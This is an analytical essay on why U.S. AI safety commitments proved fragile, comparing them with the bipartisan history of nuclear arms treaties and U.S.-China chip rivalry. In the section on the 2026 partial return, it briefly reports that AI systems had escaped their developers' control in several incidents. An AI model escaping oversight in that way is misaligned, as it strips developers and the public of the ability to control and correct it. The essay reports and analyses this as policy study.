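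The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Because Congress had never established the institute in law, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, could change its purpose. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations". Its new tasks included opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and testing for "demonstrable risks". Lutnick gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of these risks and did not mention losing control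 over AI.

Voluntary testing continued, however. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission, thanks to support from both parties and industry. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the Action Plan treated winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative. The plan directed agencies to look for rules to remove, but it also assigned the renamed institute to test advanced models for national security risks and recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems. The administration retreated further from binding rules and international promises than from studying AI's risks.

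The statement at the United Nations matters most for a future treaty. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". This broke no existing promise, and two governments could still limit AI by treaty without handing control to an international body. The day before, Trump had proposed using AI to verify compliance with the treaty that bans biological weapons. But governments hoping for a worldwide agreement had good reason to give up on Washington for now.

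### The Senate vote and the state laws

The administration could not get Congress to block state AI regulation. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on such regulation, by 215 to 214, with no Democrats in favour. The Senate's version would have denied states that regulated AI access to $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure. State attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors objected, as Eichen and colleagues describe.

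Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, agreed to a five-year compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, but then withdrew. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium, so the result exaggerates how many senators disliked it. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it and losing. Leicht pointed out that the coalition against it had no agreed alternative. Eichen and colleagues note that the vote matched public opinion but do not claim that opinion caused it. Republican governors defending their own powers may have mattered more.

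The vote still had consequences. Less than three months later, California adopted SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York and Illinois have since copied it, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. Some states were adopting binding safety rules while the federal government was abandoning its own.

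After another attempt in Congress failed, Trump signed the December order. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and put some of the states' broadband money at risk. Lawsuits can delay or weaken a state law, but the president cannot repeal it. WilmerHale thinks the new Congress is unlikely to override state AI laws broadly.

### Which explanation fits best?

The most obvious cause is the change of president, but that does not explain why Trump wanted a different policy. His administration had accepted some of the same ideas in 2019, when it joined other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in adopting principles that call for AI to be safe and for its developers to be accountable. By July 2024, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it called "dangerous".

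Between those dates Biden had made AI safety his own policy, so opposition to a predecessor is a plausible motive. The policies Trump kept are also consistent with that motive. His administration continued to test models once the institute had a new name and mission, and in June 2026 the White House announced an order that included a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still listed the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" first among Trump's achievements. But between 2019 and 2024 ChatGPT had also appeared and investors had come to have far more money at stake, so Trump might have turned against regulation no matter who had introduced it.

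The industry had access. Trump first put two venture capitalists, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, in charge of AI policy, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from safety. But OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 organisations that asked Congress in 2024 to establish the AI Safety Institute in law, and by August 2026 OpenAI was asking for more money and support for its successor. Investors' influence may explain the hostility to regulation, but it doesn't easily explain why the government neglected an institute that leading AI companies wanted.

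Trump had little reason to fear losing votes over the retreat, because few people were likely to vote on AI safety. In a poll taken from 19 to 21 January 2025, as he revoked Biden's order, 74% of each party favoured mandatory safety measures and government approval before release, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. But even after the 2026 campaign had made AI more prominent, voters ranked it near the bottom of their concerns. The Republican governors got more attention in the Senate than the public did because they were organised and had powers to lose.

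Legal form largely explains which commitments survived. Trump ended Biden's order with a signature and Lutnick changed the institute with an announcement, but state laws survived because removing them required Congress or the courts. The federal commitments were legally weak partly because of the same lack of political will. Committees in both chambers approved bills in 2024 to establish the institute in law, but Congress passed neither.

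Britain also refused to sign the Paris declaration. Its government complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025). Three days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Labour government had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by September 2026. Labour was not trying to erase a rival's policy, so this kind of retreat can happen without partisan hostility. Competition for investment or a wish to stay close to Washington could also produce it.

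But Britain kept a much stronger institute. The American one receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press. Its budget was also small under Biden, so Trump's opposition to Biden's policies cannot explain the whole difference. The best explanation is that Trump had both partisan and economic reasons to reverse the policy, and neither the law nor voters prevented him from doing so.

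### A united public was not enough

The 2025 retreat shows that party leaders can reverse AI policy without first dividing the public, so avoiding a mass campaign does not by itself protect a policy. Advocates had won Biden's order and the institute mainly by persuading officials. That approach did not save either policy, though a mass campaign might not have saved them either.

Critics of mobilization can accept that a policy may fail without sorting and still argue that sorting makes failure more likely. The invented American deal from earlier can show how much of their argument remains. In that example, opponents who won an election in a country with little party division would keep the deal with probability 0.9. If the public is united but party leaders are not, and opponents keep the deal with probability 0.5 instead, its chance of surviving one election falls from 0.925 to 0.725 (0.5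 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5), and its chance of surviving three falls from 79% to 38%.

The foreign partner's average benefit is then 3.8 units, just below its cost of 4, so it refuses the deal even though voters agree. That is still 1.4 units more than the 2.4 it would get from the deeply divided country, but in the original comparison a united public added 5.5 units. An advocate who wants a lasting agreement would also have to win over the leaders of both parties.

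Defenders of quiet advocacy can reasonably reply that a public sorted by party would have made the retreat harder to undo. Trump could return to some safety measures in 2026 without confronting his own supporters, because most Republican voters already wanted AI kept safe. Republicans who had once supported limits on emissions did not have that freedom after conservative activists turned against them, and neither did Malcolm Turnbull in Australia.

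The reply is strongest when the same party stays in power. If voters had sorted, a Republican president would have found it harder to restore safety rules, but a Democratic successor would have had more reason to restore them, just as Biden rejoined the Paris climate agreement. Policy would then have changed with each election, which would give a treaty partner little reassurance. Trump may also have unusual freedom to change his position because many Republican voters follow him. If so, his return is better evidence of his hold over his party than of what a united public allows.

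### The partial return in 2026

The federal government moved back toward AI safety in stages. An order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models, but the government kept it secret. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). By then AI systems had escaped their developers' control in several incidents. The Associated Press reports that Trump made several policy changes after an Anthropic employee resigned with a warning about the technology.

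On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking.
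2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
4. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

Alignment and unintended hacking relate to loss of control, which the institute left out of its list of example risks in 2025. The accord therefore brought back, in substance, a concern that the administration had pushed aside. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies choose their own auditors and the accord does not set a common testing method. The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

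On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a term he said better captured the technology's promise, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Within two weeks, the former AI Safety Institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order probably explains the new name, which does not mean that the institute had begun to address the danger of superintelligence in the researchers' sense of the word.

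By then the institute had become much less stable. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over temporarily. The institute also stopped publishing its evaluations. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move might bring the institute more money and influence, but it would also tie its work more closely to one president.

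### Is the return more durable?

The accord is legally weaker than Biden's order, which required some companies to report to the government. Any company can abandon the accord without breaking the law. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the accord's steps into law later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Until Congress does so, the accord depends on the companies' interests and on Trump's continued attention.

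The accord is in a stronger political position than Biden's order, which never had comparable support from the other party. A Republican successor would have to abandon Trump's own policy to drop the accord, and a Democrat would probably want to replace it with stricter rules. But it would become part of the dispute between the parties if Democrats dismissed it as a favour to Trump's allies in the industry and started again, or if Republicans came to defend self-regulation as their party's alternative to law.

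Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until early 2027, to recommend a federal response, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. WilmerHale expects the new Democratic Congress to investigate how the institute's mission and independence have changed. Congress could give the institute a legal basis that a later president could not remove alone, and require it to publish its findings.

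The return has so far been mostly domestic. In February 2026 the American delegation to an AI summit in India again promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Washington agreed in September to hold talks with China on AI, but the accord itself contains no promise to another country. Foreign governments can see that Trump now takes some of the risks more seriously, but the United States still hasn't promised them that it will limit advanced AI, so they can't yet see whether such a promise would survive the next election.

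## What kept nuclear arms control partly bipartisan?

Since 1963 the United States has signed a series of treaties with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to limit nuclear weapons, and most of them passed the Senate with votes from both parties. Republican presidents negotiated many of these treaties, and Democratic presidents won over some Republican senators by agreeing to spend more on weapons the treaties did not cover. Republican support became unreliable in the late 1990s, mainly for treaties that came to a vote under a Democratic president.

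### The votes in the Senate

| Year | Treaty | President at the time | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, banning all but underground nuclear tests | Kennedy (D) | 80–19 | 55–11 | 25–8 |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limiting defences against missiles | Nixon (R) | 88–2 | 98% in favour | 98% in favour |
| 1979 | SALT II, limiting long-range missiles and bombers | Carter (D) | No vote | – | – |
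| 1988 | INF Treaty, banning land-based missiles of intermediate range | Reagan (R) | 93–5 | 51–1 | 42–4 |
| 1992 | START I, cutting long-range nuclear forces | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 93–6 | 55–1 | 38–5 |
| 1997 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Clinton (D) | 74–26 | 45–0 | 29–26 |
| 1999 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, banning all nuclear tests | Clinton (D) | 48–51, rejected | 44–0 | 4–51 |
| 2003 | Moscow Treaty, cutting deployed warheads | G. W. Bush (R) | 95–0 | Unanimous | Unanimous |
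| 2010 | New START, cutting deployed warheads further | Obama (D) | 71–26 | 56–0 | 13–26 |

The 51 Republicans against the test ban include Bob Smith of New Hampshire, who had left the party for a few months. Two independents also voted for New START.

Opposition came from both parties at first. In 1963, a quarter of Republican senators and a sixth of Democratic senators voted against the Limited Test Ban Treaty, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Senate Votes to Ratify Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. For decades afterwards, the opponents were a small, stable group. The Los Angeles Times (1988) listed five senators who voted against the INF Treaty, four Republicans and a Democrat. Four of the five also opposed START I, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992).

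The parties began to split over nuclear testing. In August 1992 the Senate voted 68 to 26 to suspend tests, against President George H. W. Bush's wishes. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reports that Democrats voted 51 to 3 in favour and Republicans 23 to 17 against. Two months later 88% of Republican senators voted for START I, which Bush had signed.

The president's party seems to have mattered more than the date. At least 88% of Republicans supported each of the four treaties that came to a vote under a Republican president. Under Democratic presidents, Republican support ranged from 7% to 76%. An exception was START II, a treaty for further cuts that Bush had signed, which the Senate approved by 87 to 4 in 1996, under President Clinton. Eight votes are too few to prove much, and Republican presidents may have signed easier treaties.

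Bush had also signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Clinton's *Statement on the Senate Decision To Bring the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) noted that the Reagan administration had started it. Nearly half of Republican senators still voted against it (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 51*), so a treaty's Republican origins did not guarantee Republican votes when a Democratic president asked for them.

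The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was the first security treaty to fail in the Senate since the Treaty of Versailles (Arms Control Association, *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*). Leaders of both parties had tried to postpone the vote, probably until 2001, but their talks collapsed the day it was held (USIS, *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1999). Joe Biden, then a senator, warned that the real issue was "ending the regime of arms control" (Congressional Record, *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote*, 1999). He doubted that START II could take effect after such a defeat, and it never did.

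### Why hawks find agreements easier to sell

President Richard Nixon built his career on hostility to communism, then visited communist China in 1972. Political scientists use the phrase "Nixon to China" for the idea that hawks, politicians known for toughness toward rivals, can make peace more easily than doves, who are known for conciliation. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi, 1998) sets out one version, in which voters know less than the president about whether a policy is wise, so they judge it partly by who proposes it. If a hawk proposes concessions, voters infer that circumstances justify the concessions.

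Suppose senators think a treaty has a 50% chance of being safe. A dove would propose every safe treaty and 80% of unsafe ones. A hawk would propose 60% of safe treaties and only 5% of unsafe ones. Senators should then put the chance that the treaty is safe at 56% (0.5 ÷ 0.9) if the dove proposes it and 92% (0.3 ÷ 0.325) if the hawk does.

Kenneth Schultz applied similar reasoning to international rivals in *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005). In his model, a leader decides whether to make an offer that the rival might exploit, knowing that voters will judge the result. A dove who is exploited looks naive, which confirms what voters already suspected. An extreme hawk does not want to make the offer. Moderate hawks are therefore in the best position to start cooperation.

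Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the idea in survey experiments. They described a fictional president to Americans, varying whether he was a hawk or a dove and whether he made a conciliatory move toward a rival. Hawks lost less support than doves did when they made such a move. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when it came from a hawk, and they were more likely to see a hawk who sought peace as a moderate. The hawk's advantage remained whether or not the effort succeeded.

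But hawks may face more suspicion abroad. In a 2021 experiment, 2,186 Americans read about a future Russian leader who closed one of his country's seven Arctic bases, in a region where the United States was stronger. About 30% wanted to close American bases in return if he was known as a hawk, and 46% if he was known as a dove. In a parallel experiment where Russia was stronger, about 17% would reciprocate a hawk's gesture, and his reputation made almost no difference. If Chinese officials reason the same way, the president best able to win Senate votes for an AI treaty could be the one they trust least. That would make a treaty harder but not impossible, since China's leaders did respond to Nixon.

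An upcoming election may also lead a hawk to reject a deal that would benefit both countries. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models hawks as having more leverage in later negotiations because they can credibly threaten to walk away, and voters who look ahead may value that leverage.

### The ratification premium

Leaders seen as dovish do get treaties approved, but they must make additional concessions at home. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) call these concessions a ratification premium. Their model, in *The Ratification Premium*, has three American politicians: a president, a pivotal senator whose vote decides whether the treaty passes, and an endorser, who is a senator specialising in defence. The president and the endorser know whether the rival will comply with the treaty, but the pivotal senator does not.

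Kreps and colleagues describe what each politician wants with one formula:

U = (1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources that the country spends on its military, and f is the same share for the rival. The first part of the formula is what remains for use at home. The second part is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing over, multiplied by g, how much the politician values that share. Hawks have a higher g than doves.

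Suppose both countries spend 25% and a treaty would cut both to 15%, but the rival will cheat and stay at 25%. A dove with a g of 0.64 gets 1.07 without the treaty (0.75 + 0.64 × 0.5) and 1.09 with it (0.85 + 0.64 × 0.375), so the dove would sign even if it expected the rival to cheat. A hawk with a g of 1 gets 1.25 without the treaty and about 1.23 with it, so the hawk would refuse.

Defence specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, so their support can show the pivotal senator that a treaty is safe in a way that a dove's does not. Being more hawkish, they also want something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not limit.

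The endorsement can persuade other senators even if they know that the president made concessions to get it. An endorser would demand more to support an unsafe treaty than a safe one, so small concessions suggest that the treaty is safe. But senators have to judge whether the concessions were small, which is hard when the endorser wanted the spending anyway.

In the model, a senator who gains from denying the president a victory behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator without that motive. As polarization grows, more Democratic presidents have to offer a premium, the premium increases, and the cuts they can obtain shrink. Some presidents will choose an executive agreement instead of a treaty, as Obama did with Iran.

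Kreps and colleagues compare Nixon's experience with President Jimmy Carter's. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted a new submarine and bomber in return for supporting Nixon's first agreements with the Soviet Union. Nixon agreed, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway" what the chiefs asked for. Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, accepted a promise that the next treaty would correct the Soviet advantage in missile numbers.

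Carter had spoken of eliminating nuclear weapons and had cancelled the bomber. When he signed SALT II in June 1979, Jackson compared it to appeasement. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, who was preparing to run for president, also opposed it. Carter turned to Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence. Nunn wanted the defence budget to rise by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation, more than the 3% Carter had requested. In December Carter announced an increase of about 4%. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on a Senate vote on the treaty.

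The political scientist Dan Caldwell believes the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in August. Nobody can verify that, but Carter had to bargain with senators in his own party over spending he did not want, which supports the main claim. Both countries nevertheless observed most of the treaty's limits until 1986.

### New START

The Moscow Treaty and New START make a closer comparison because both limited deployed warheads. The Moscow Treaty had no inspection system of its own. Kucia's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays* reports that several Democrats strongly criticised it. John Kerry called it as flimsy a treaty as any the Senate had considered, but he and every other senator present voted for it, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003).

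New START, which Obama signed in April 2010, had new inspections and a somewhat lower warhead limit. Republicans said it might restrict missile defence, it left out short-range weapons, and Obama was too eager for a deal. Jeff Sessions of Alabama argued that someone who wanted a world without nuclear weapons could not negotiate effectively. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy for Obama, told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have relied on a "trust us" argument, but legislators did not believe Obama had obtained the best deal.

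Obama needed nine Republican votes if all 100 senators voted. Senate Republicans looked to Jon Kyl of Arizona, their second-ranking leader, to bargain for them.

| Date in 2010 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Obama sent the treaty to the Senate with a promise of $80 billion over ten years to modernize nuclear weapons and laboratories |
| September | The Foreign Relations Committee approved it 14–4, with three Republicans in favour |
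| Early November | Republicans made large gains in the midterm elections |
| Mid-November | Obama raised the promise to about $85 billion, but Kyl said that the Senate should not vote that year |
| December | Obama assured senators in a letter that the treaty would not limit missile defence, and the Senate approved it 71–26 |

After the elections, a Senate aide told the Arms Control Association that "the price for New START just went up". Obama decided to seek a vote before the new Congress met, without Kyl's support. Bob Corker of Tennessee, one of the three Republicans Council for a Livable World named as supporters in committee, gave the endorsement that Kyl had declined to give. Officials also recruited respected Republicans outside the Senate, including secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents. Isaacs and Reif, in *New START Debate*, credited the result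 to agreement among military officers and former officials of both parties.

ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* lists 13 Republican votes for the treaty and 26 against. Three of the 13, Robert Bennett, Judd Gregg and George Voinovich, were about to leave Congress and had little to fear from Republican primary voters. If Obama had waited a few weeks, he would have lost their votes and faced a more Republican Senate.

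It is hard to say how many votes the money won. Kyl got most of what he asked for and still voted no. Obama also accepted that the weapons needed some modernization, so not all of the $85 billion was a concession. Russia's 2008 war with Georgia had worsened relations since the Moscow Treaty, which gave senators another reason for doubt. But it is difficult to explain without partisanship why senators unanimously approved a treaty with weak verification and then fought bitterly over one with stronger verification.

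The public barely noticed the fight over New START. A Pew survey in December 2010 found that most Americans supported the treaty but that 83% had heard little or nothing about it. Two-thirds of the Republican senators who voted still opposed it. By contrast, the INF Treaty passed the Senate easily in 1988, after a decade in which the nuclear freeze campaign put heavy public pressure on Reagan. Low public attention was therefore neither enough to keep arms control bipartisan nor necessary for agreement.

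### Generals, observers and inspections

Military testimony reassured senators who could not judge the technical details. Kreps and colleagues consider the Joint Chiefs' support necessary for approval but not always sufficient. For example, the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999 even though the chiefs supported it.

Senators also took part in the negotiations. In 1985 the Senate's leaders created the Arms Control Observer Group, with members from both parties, partly to avoid another failure like SALT II. Its members visited the talks in Geneva, were briefed and could raise objections before the negotiators finished a treaty. This made it harder for them to claim later that the president had surprised them. Senators with early access could still ask for more after the signing, as Kyl did with New START after co-chairing the group's successor during the talks.

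Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar built support on more practical grounds. As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, they wrote a law to spend American defence money on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, and the Senate approved it 86 to 8. Over the next two decades the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. Hawks could defend each deactivation to voters as a visible benefit, and American contractors did some of the work.

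Verification had a less consistent effect. In 1963 the Soviet government objected to inspections on its territory. Negotiators removed the need for inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The INF Treaty included inspections, which helped Reagan defend it to conservatives. The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty unanimously, though it provided for hardly any inspections. Senators seem to demand more proof of compliance when they trust the president less.

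Many of the treaties also suited American interests. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Even before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention, American law required the country to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so the treaty mainly obliged others to do the same. The main American chemical trade association lobbied for the treaty because its members would restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

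### What the votes cost

Presidents won support by accepting narrower treaties as well as by spending money. The Limited Test Ban Treaty moved nuclear tests underground without making them rarer, and the Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that underground testing continued. Nixon did not seek a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, in part because the chiefs would have opposed it. The United States and the Soviet Union then deployed thousands of those warheads.

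Some of the concessions made to win Senate support were not military. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held up the Chemical Weapons Convention until Clinton agreed to reorganise the foreign policy agencies, which included closing the separate arms control agency. The Senate's resolution also attached 28 conditions, and Clinton's *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) described the resolution as having "unusual breadth and scope".

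In the model, the treaty and the payment either both take effect or both fail. In practice, a president who agrees to more weapons to win support for a treaty may end up with only the weapons. Carter's defence increase survived the failure of SALT II, and the modernization programme that Obama promised for New START has outlasted the treaty. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. Most of that money would have been needed without New START, because the weapons were ageing and relations with Russia and China had worsened.

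### Did bipartisan approval make treaties last?

Wide majorities did not protect treaties permanently. Republican presidents withdrew from three that earlier Republican presidents had signed.

| Treaty | Signed under | How it ended | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Nixon | G. W. Bush withdrew, 2002 | 30 years |
| INF Treaty | Reagan | Trump withdrew, 2019 | 31 years |
| Open Skies Treaty, allowing unarmed observation flights | G. H. W. Bush | Trump withdrew, 2020 | Almost 19 years |
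| New START | Obama | Expired, February 2026 | 15 years |

The United States left the INF Treaty partly for nonpartisan reasons. In 2014 the Obama administration had accused Russia of violating the treaty, which also did not limit China's missiles. The end of the ABM Treaty fits a partisan explanation better, because missile defence had become a Republican cause by the mid-1990s. As with the UN climate convention, the Senate's earlier vote for the treaty did little to protect it once one party had changed its position.

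New START, the treaty with the narrowest approval, lasted as long as its terms allowed. It nearly expired in 2021 because Trump did not extend it in his first term. Biden took office 16 days before the deadline and agreed with Vladimir Putin to the one extension the treaty permitted. Russia stopped taking part in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the two governments had no replacement ready when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

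A hawk's signature is therefore good evidence to a foreign government that a treaty can pass the Senate, but weaker evidence that the hawk's party will keep it. Even so, a limit on dangerous AI that lasted 30 years would be a considerable achievement.

### Which supports could exist for limits on AI?

Some of the conditions that kept nuclear arms control partly bipartisan could exist for AI fairly soon. The Senate could create an observer group for the AI talks that Washington and Beijing agreed to hold, at almost no cost. John Thune and Josh Hawley, who have both taken up catastrophic AI risk, are possible endorsers, and other Republicans could follow them as senators once followed Nunn. Congress could also imitate the Nunn-Lugar programme by paying for ways to verify limits on AI training, although inspectors would have no dismantled missiles to count.

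Military support will be harder to find for limits on AI than it was for nuclear arms control. The Joint Chiefs could accept a limit on one weapon because they got another, and because under a treaty they knew what their opponent would have. The armed forces do not own the most advanced AI systems and mostly want to use them. Officers might favour narrow rules, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but they have no obvious reason to ask for a general limit on AI companies.

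AI companies could be a substitute, as the chemical industry was in 1997, but the industry funded both sides of the midterm fight over regulation. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups lobby on arms control, so the president bargains with a handful of senators. AI is more like trade, where many groups lobby and inform Congress, leaving a president with more people to win over and less of an information advantage.

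The most serious difficulty may be finding a concession that wins hawks' votes without undermining the treaty. To win votes for New START, Obama could fund new bombers and laboratories without breaking the treaty's limit on deployed warheads, and Russia did not object. A president seeking votes for an AI treaty might offer hawks more computing power for the armed forces or an exemption for military systems. But the same chips can train both military and civilian models, so the concession could allow the systems the treaty was meant to prevent. China would also have more reason to object than Russia did, because restraint would become riskier for it.

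## Does agreement on competing with China make AI agreements harder?

Both American parties want to stay ahead of China, which probably makes broad limits on AI harder to reach because such limits could reduce the United States' lead. This has not prevented smaller agreements. American and Chinese leaders endorsed human control over some military decisions in 2024 and again in 2026, and they have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

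### What both parties have supported

Democrats and Republicans have cooperated on AI mainly by strengthening American industry or by keeping American technology from China.

| Date | Measure | Vote in Congress | Support from both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | CHIPS and Science Act, with about $52 billion for the American chip industry | Senate 64–33, House 243–187 | 17 Republican senators and 24 Republicans in the House joined the Democrats |
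| October 2022 | Export controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them | None | Biden imposed them and Trump kept most of them |
| January 2023 | House select committee on China | House 365–65 | 146 Democrats joined the Republicans |
| January 2026 | Remote Access Security Act, extending export controls to chips that customers rent online | House 369–22 | Large majorities of both parties |

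The parties have agreed more on restricting China than on spending money to compete with it. Most House Republicans voted against the CHIPS Act, and in 2025 Trump asked Congress to repeal it. The Select Committee on the CCP has had steadier support, but its purpose is to counter China. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called China "our foremost enemy". A president who wanted a treaty with Beijing would need votes from members who describe China this way.

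### The dispute over chips

The consensus broke down over whether to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that Biden's rules had kept out of the country. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Supporters, including his adviser David Sacks, argued that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Opponents in both parties said the chips would help China train better models and strengthen its military. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, with broad support from both parties, a bill that would let Congress block such sales.

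The main division was therefore between the president and members of Congress from both parties. All of them wanted the United States to stay ahead, but they disagreed about whether selling chips would help.

By November 2026 the administration had become stricter, issuing a rule that requires a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Chip sales to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, also need licences because officials think buyers there might pass the chips on.

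A scandal may have hastened the rule. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy for Biden, said the controversy drove the decision. House Democrats asked for records of how officials had handled the Megaspeed case, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026). Both parties can want controls and still fight over who enforced them badly.

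Two days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries. VOA does not specify which understandings the ministry meant, but the accusation shows how a measure with support from both American parties can make the United States look unreliable to China, whose trust an AI agreement would need.

### One argument for several policies

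Samm Sacks of the research organisation New America told Transformer, for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Invoking China is useful because it can support conflicting policies.

| Policy | How the China argument supports it | What it implies for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Foreign adversaries could steal or misuse a dangerous American model | Compatible with one |
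| Export controls | China needs American chips to catch up | Could give China a reason to bargain, or a reason to distrust |
| Fewer rules on companies | Rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones continued | Against most limits |

Companies and security officials have long used talk of a race with China to resist regulation. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes how they used it against regulation of large American technology companies, including on competition and data privacy. More recently, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

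A senator can support any of these policies without believing that China would keep a promise, or that the United States should make one. To support a treaty, the senator would also have to believe that both countries would be safer if both held back, and that inspectors could catch cheating.

The invented deal from earlier shows why this kind of unity may not reassure a foreign partner. In the deeply divided country, the deal had a 24% chance of surviving three elections. Suppose instead that the parties agree with each other, but both are so wary of the partner that whichever one wins an election has only a 60% chance of keeping the deal. The deal's chance of surviving three elections is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, which is slightly lower than in the divided country.

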